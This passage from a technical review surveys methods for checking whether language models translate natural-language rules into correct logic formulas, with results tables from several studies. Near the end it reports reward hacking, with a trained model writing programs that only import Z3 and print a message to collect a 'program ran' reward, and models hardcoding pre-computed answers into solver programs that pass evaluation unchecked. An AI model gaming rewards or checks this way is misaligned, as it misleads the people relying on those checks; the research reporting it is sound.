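Another approach is to translate everything into formulas and estimate which translations to distrust. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, had models write 100 formalizations of each question in SMT-LIB. A program then counted how often the formalizations used each rule of SMT-LIB's grammar. The measure of variation is called grammar entropy. For one type of expression A, it is:

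H(A) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

Here p(r) is the share of expressions of type A that the model built using rule r. The entropy is 0 if the model always uses the same rule and 1 bit if it uses two rules equally often. The overall score averages the entropy over all types of expression, weighted by how often each type occurs.

The next table shows how well three signals identified formalizations that led to wrong answers. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong case has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge.

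| Model and benchmark | Grammar entropy | Disagreement between solver results | Learned combination of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Standard measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates, scored between 0.52 and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3.

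The most impressive result is for o3-mini on ProofWriter, where the error rate of 1.06 percent matches one wrong answer in 94. The AUROC of 0.93 then means only that this answer had higher entropy than about 93 percent of the correct ones. According to the abstract, selective checking reduces errors by 14 to 100 percent, and the 100 percent comes from removing this one wrong answer. For Gemini on the same benchmark, grammar entropy was hardly better than guessing.

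The other gains were moderate. With the learned combination, leaving out a tenth of the StrategyQA questions lowered o3-mini's error rate from 22.0 to 15.6 percent, and leaving out a twentieth lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 37.0 to 33.7 percent. Even these gains may be overstated, because the combination used about 20 measures on roughly 100 questions, and Ganguly and colleagues don't mention a separate test set.

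Grammar entropy measures differences in form, which don't always correspond to differences in meaning. "If A, then B" and "not A, or B" are equivalent, but a model that alternates between them has a higher entropy. A swapped comparison, such as b < a for a < b, uses the same grammar rules and leaves the entropy unchanged.

One published example compares the number of people related to Genghis Khan with the number related to Julius Caesar. Of the four formalizations shown, one assumes at least 1,000,000 for Genghis Khan and at most 500,000 for Caesar, and another assumes 16 and 1. All four also assert outright that Genghis Khan's number is larger, which is what they should establish.

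The uncertainty study left out FOLIO because the models could not formalize it reliably enough, so its results don't show how well these signals work on the benchmark with the most natural prose.

### Who decides what counts as threatening?

Variation between formalizations can point to a vague word, as VERGE's vote can with "Ben speaks soon after Ana". But a model that always put Ben in the next slot would show no variation, even though "soon" would be just as vague. Similarly, Logitext's test could classify a borderline post as threatening 100 times out of 100. Both results show how a model uses a word. They can't show which cases a rule's writers meant the word to cover, and the writers may never have decided.

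The people responsible for a rule can clarify a vague condition by adding definitions and examples. The fraud policy describes relationship fraud as usually involving a fake identity and an attempt to get money. It also lists "young guy looking for love, prefer to date rich older women" as a medium-risk case, which few readers would have guessed from that description. Logitext's printed testing prompt includes the marked conditions but not the rest of the policy, so an example like this would reach the model only if it were part of a marked condition.

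The formula can at least show when a vague word affects the outcome. Under the forum's rule, a post that names nobody stays up even if it is threatening. If the post names a private person, the outcome depends entirely on whether it is threatening. A system could evaluate the formula with t true and with t false, and refer a post to a human reviewer only if the results differ and the wording is borderline.

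## Does the formula say what the sentence says?

A model can also mistranslate a sentence that isn't vague. Suppose a conference programme states that every speaker with slides gets a microphone, and that Ana gets one. The correct formula for the rule is ∀x (Slides(x) → Microphone(x)). If the model reverses the conditional and writes ∀x (Microphone(x) → Slides(x)), Z3 reports that "Ana has slides" is entailed. The proof is correct, but it relies on a rule that the programme doesn't contain. With the right formula, the verdict would be "possible".

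A wrong formula may also leave the verdict unchanged. If the programme also states that Ana has slides, the solver returns "entailed" for both formulas. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* calls this verdict-preserving unfaithfulness. A check that uses only the verdict can't detect it, so the remedies compare the formula with something else, such as concrete cases or a second translation.

### Testing the formula on concrete cases

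Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, test formulas much as programmers test code. They call the method semantic self-verification (SSV). In one law school question, six technicians repair radios, televisions and VCRs, and Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A misplaced quantifier changes the meaning:

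- Correct: ∀m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))
- Wrong: ∃m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))

The wrong formula requires only that there is some type of machine that they don't both repair.

For each constraint, the model writes one case that the sentence allows and one that it forbids. Here, the allowed case is that Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and the forbidden case is that both repair televisions. Z3 checks each case together with the formula, and the result should be satisfiable for the allowed case and unsatisfiable for the forbidden one. The wrong formula fails the test because it lets both women repair televisions as long as they don't share some other type. SSV can then give the failed case to the model to help it fix the program.

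The table shows the results with GPT-4, in percent. An answer counts towards coverage if it passes all the tests.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Precision, original labels | Precision, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 71.3 | 21.7 | 94.0 | 100 |
| FOLIO | 80.9 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 100 |
| LogicalDeduction | 89.7 | 43.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | 100 | 66.0 | 100 | 100 |
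| ProofWriter | 98.0 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 100 |

On AR-LSAT, 50 of 230 answers passed. Three of them disagreed with the dataset's labels, but the original exam answers showed that the labels were wrong. All 50 were therefore correct, but with a sample this small, the true error rate among passing answers could still be as high as about 6 percent. Across all five benchmarks, about 1,000 answers passed, but more than three quarters of these were on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, the two with the simplest language.

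SSV reached 71.3 percent accuracy on AR-LSAT, compared with 43.0 percent for Logic-LM using the same model. Without the repairs and repeated sampling, SSV scored 55.7 percent, so nearly half of its improvement over Logic-LM came from better code generation.

Far fewer answers passed the tests with GPT-3.5, but a pass was still fairly reliable. No answers passed on AR-LSAT or LogicalDeduction. On ProofWriter, 16.2 percent passed, with a precision of 95.9 percent on the corrected labels. In one of the few errors, GPT-3.5 translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the program and the test case. In another, it gave "nice" and "kind" the same name, and no test described someone who was one but not the other.

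Testing two cases per constraint can also miss a subtler mistake. If a model translates "at most two antibiotics" as "exactly two", an allowed case with two antibiotics and a forbidden case with three both give the expected results. Only a case with fewer than two would reveal the error.

The model writes the tests from the English comments in its own program, so it writes no test for a sentence that the program omits or for an unstated premise, such as the rule that two speakers can't share a slot.

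### Translating the formula back into English

A round-trip check translates a formula back into English, then translates that English into a second formula. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses Z3 to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model compares the original sentence, the English back-translation and both formulas, identifies the first translation that changed the meaning, and repairs it. The system allows up to three repairs.

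The test covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The table shows the percentage of rules that passed. "Start again" means repeating all three translations without a diagnosis.

| Rules and model | No repair | Start again | Diagnose and repair | Diagnosis by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | same |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
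| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 | same |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing faults. It attributed the fault to the first translation in 83 percent of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97 percent on wildlife rules, mainly because the prompt told it to check that translation first and stop at the first fault.

A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean better formulas. Only the first translation produces the formula the user wants, and repairing either of the other two leaves that formula unchanged. Claude blamed the first translation in 25 percent of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32 percent for wildlife rules, so most of its repairs were to the checking process.

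A more basic problem is that a wrong formula can pass the round-trip check even when the later translations are accurate. The reversed rule about microphones translates back as "every speaker with a microphone has slides", which a careful model would turn into the same wrong formula, so the two formulas match and the check passes. The equivalence test never compares the formula with the original sentence. The test can still be informative, because a rule that is hard to translate once may also cause errors later in the loop. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that an omission in the first formula can persist through the loop, and treat a match as evidence rather than proof.

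They also had a small language model compare the original rules with the back-translations. After repair, it found a contradiction or an unrelated meaning for 9 to 24 percent of the rules that passed and 14 to 46 percent of those that failed, depending on the model and the type of rule. One of the researchers then judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the check's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors, so most of these failures were false alarms. The sample contained no seriously wrong formulas, so it can't show whether the check catches them.

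*Beyond Solver Verdicts* includes a harder test, in which the wrong formulas give the same verdict as the right ones. A round-trip check told them apart with an AUROC of 0.578, where guessing would give 0.5. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that round trips are not always a reliable test of the first translation. Its method compares the back-translation with the original clause by clause, in both directions, so the check at least includes the source text.

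### Why agreement can be weak evidence

As with LINC's and VERGE's votes, repeated attempts by one model mostly remove random slips. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its translations wrong. If its errors are random and independent, three attempts will all be wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time. But if it consistently misreads the same 10 percent of sentences, all three attempts will agree on a wrong formula for one sentence in ten. (These are illustrative numbers.)

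Agreement still has some value. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, voting over five samples identified wrong formulas with an AUROC of 0.863. But a model can misread a sentence and still produce a consistent set of formulas. In an example from Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning included this interpretation, but the model judge missed the change in meaning.

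Disagreement between formulas for the same sentence is often more informative than agreement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, and uses a situation where the formulas give different results to clarify the requirement in English.

### Amazon's service and human review

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks combine repeated translation with optional human review. The service first turns a company's policy document into a policy model, a list of variables and logical rules. Experts can read the rules, test them on examples and correct them before the service uses them to check a chatbot's answers. For each answer, three language models translate the claims into the policy model's vocabulary. By default, all three translations must agree before the solver can approve a claim.

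Under this rule, the service made the 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions mentioned earlier. An and colleagues describe this as 99.4 percent soundness, which they define as:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

But the service approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9 percent. Soundness doesn't penalize failing to approve valid answers, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 percent.

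Soundness also differs from the probability that an approved answer is correct. Of the service's 179 approvals, 94.4 percent were correct. A panel of three model judges, whose approval had to be unanimous, was almost as precise, at 92.4 percent. It confirmed 366 valid answers but also approved 30 wrong ones. The service made a third as many wrong approvals but confirmed less than half as many valid answers.

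The three models translate only the answer, and all use the same policy model. If a rule in the policy model is wrong, their translations can match perfectly and a wrong answer can still pass. The main test used policy models that nobody had reviewed.

An and colleagues studied how human review affects the automatic translation of an airline's refund policy into logic. The policy first denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions. The translation turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. This rule conflicted with another that granted refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The service reported the case as impossible and showed the conflicting rules, which helped the reviewer find the mistake.

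Reviewing the rules raised the share of valid answers that were confirmed from 25.0 to 45.5 percent and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 62 items, and the reviewers used some of them while editing the rules, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. The review took several hours, but a company can reuse the corrected policy model for every later answer.

Some questions required a decision about the policy itself. For example, the document says passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether those who travelled anyway qualify. Translating the rule into logic more times can reveal this ambiguity but can't resolve it.

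The service also returns examples of how an unconfirmed answer could be right or wrong, and a chatbot can use them to revise the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. The service itself judged the revisions, so these figures don't measure how many answers were correct.

### Checking against a grammar or a trained verifier

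Another way to avoid shared mistakes is to derive the sentence's meaning without a language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English to find the possible structures of a sentence and convert them into formulas. Z3 then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

The method allows for ambiguity. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book. FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading, although the context may rule one of them out. It rejects a formula only if it has examined every reading and none matches. If the grammar can't handle the sentence or the search is incomplete, FOL-Proof abstains.

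When FOL-Proof screened translations for a reasoning system, every answer the system returned was correct. However, the three established benchmarks in the experiments, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and RuleTaker, consist of simple statements and rules. The supported logic has no arithmetic and no way to state that two things are identical, so it can't express many scheduling conditions or tax rules.

FOL-Proof can also guide repairs. With feedback, the repair rate rose from 4.8 to 22.8 percent. It reached 62.6 percent when the model was given the closest formula derived from the grammar, which was already close to the answer.

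*Beyond Solver Verdicts* instead trains a language model to detect wrong translations. During training, Z3 labels each formula by testing whether it is equivalent to a reference formula. After training, the model receives only the problem and the candidate formula. It scored an AUROC of 0.961 on translations similar to its training data, but only 0.830 on FOLIO and 0.642 on LogicNLI, another logic benchmark.

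A formula can be a faithful translation without being equivalent to the reference, since the reference may capture only one reasonable reading. On a set of disputed formulas, the trained verifier predicted equivalence to the reference better than an ordinary model judge, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.654. The ordinary judge was better at predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the text, with an AUROC of 0.778 against 0.679.

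The verifier also helped only modestly in practice. A system that used it raised accuracy from 65.5 to 76.8 percent, but 9.3 of those 11.3 points came from sampling five translations and voting among them. Using the verifier to decide when to try again and which translations to count added about two points.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

Benchmarks usually score the final answer, which can be right even if the formula is wrong. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) measured answers and formulas separately. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write solver programs for puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Each puzzle starts as a formula, which another model turns into a story, so Z3 can compare the trained model's formula with the original.

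During training, the model received one point for a correct answer, one for an equivalent formula, and 0.1 each for a readable answer and a program that ran. It lost slightly more than one point for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The table shows the effect of removing the reward for equivalence, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Correct answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
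| With the equivalence reward | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Without the equivalence reward | 91.2% | 80.6% |

If both columns cover the same questions, at least 10.6 percent of the answers without the reward, and at least 3.2 percent with it, were right even though the formula was not equivalent. The puzzles have yes-or-no answers, so a wrong formula often gives the right answer by chance.

Without the equivalence reward, the model also learned to write programs that only imported Z3 and printed a message confirming the import. These programs earned the reward for running but solved nothing. Rewarding equivalence discourages this but requires a reference formula, which real contracts and policies don't have.

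A program can also take its answer from the model's earlier reasoning. In the planning experiments described earlier, some models worked out answers before they wrote their programs. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how often this happens.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B were given 100 problems from each of four datasets: calendar scheduling, meeting planning, ZebraLogic and a block-stacking task. The models had to write a program to solve each problem instead of solving it themselves. Some programs used ordinary Python, and the others used Z3 or, for block stacking, a planning language. This produced 2,000 responses. A separate language model then labelled each paragraph of reasoning by whether it involved trying out, assigning or ruling out values.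 Its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

The models did some of the solver's work in 85 percent of the responses, and this work took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens. In 77 percent of the responses, the model reached a complete answer before writing the program. Most programs then computed the answer again, so the main drawback was wasted effort. The amount of this reasoning had no detectable effect on accuracy.

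Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9 percent) took at least part of the answer from the reasoning:

| How the program used the earlier answer | Programs |
|---|---|
| Printed it without computing anything | 47 |
| Fixed some of its values in advance | 88 |
| Arranged the search so that it would find that answer | 28 |

A program that only prints the answer from the model's earlier reasoning does not check that answer. All 26 such programs whose earlier answer was correct passed the usual evaluation, and all 19 whose earlier answer was wrong failed. When the earlier answer was wrong but the program searched independently, 32 percent of the programs still found a correct solution. Another 44 percent reached the same wrong answer, in many cases probably because the model had misread the problem in both the reasoning and the program.

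Of the 47 programs that only printed an answer, 40 were Python programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for meeting planning. The models generally did more of the solving themselves when they wrote Python, which requires them to design the search, than when they used Z3.

Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the share of reasoning spent on solving by about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues got a much larger reduction by replacing names, times and places with placeholders and giving the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97 percent of the solver-like reasoning without lowering accuracy. It also made it impossible for a program to contain a ready-made answer, though the program could still contain a wrong constraint. They tested placeholders only on calendar scheduling and meeting planning, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem.
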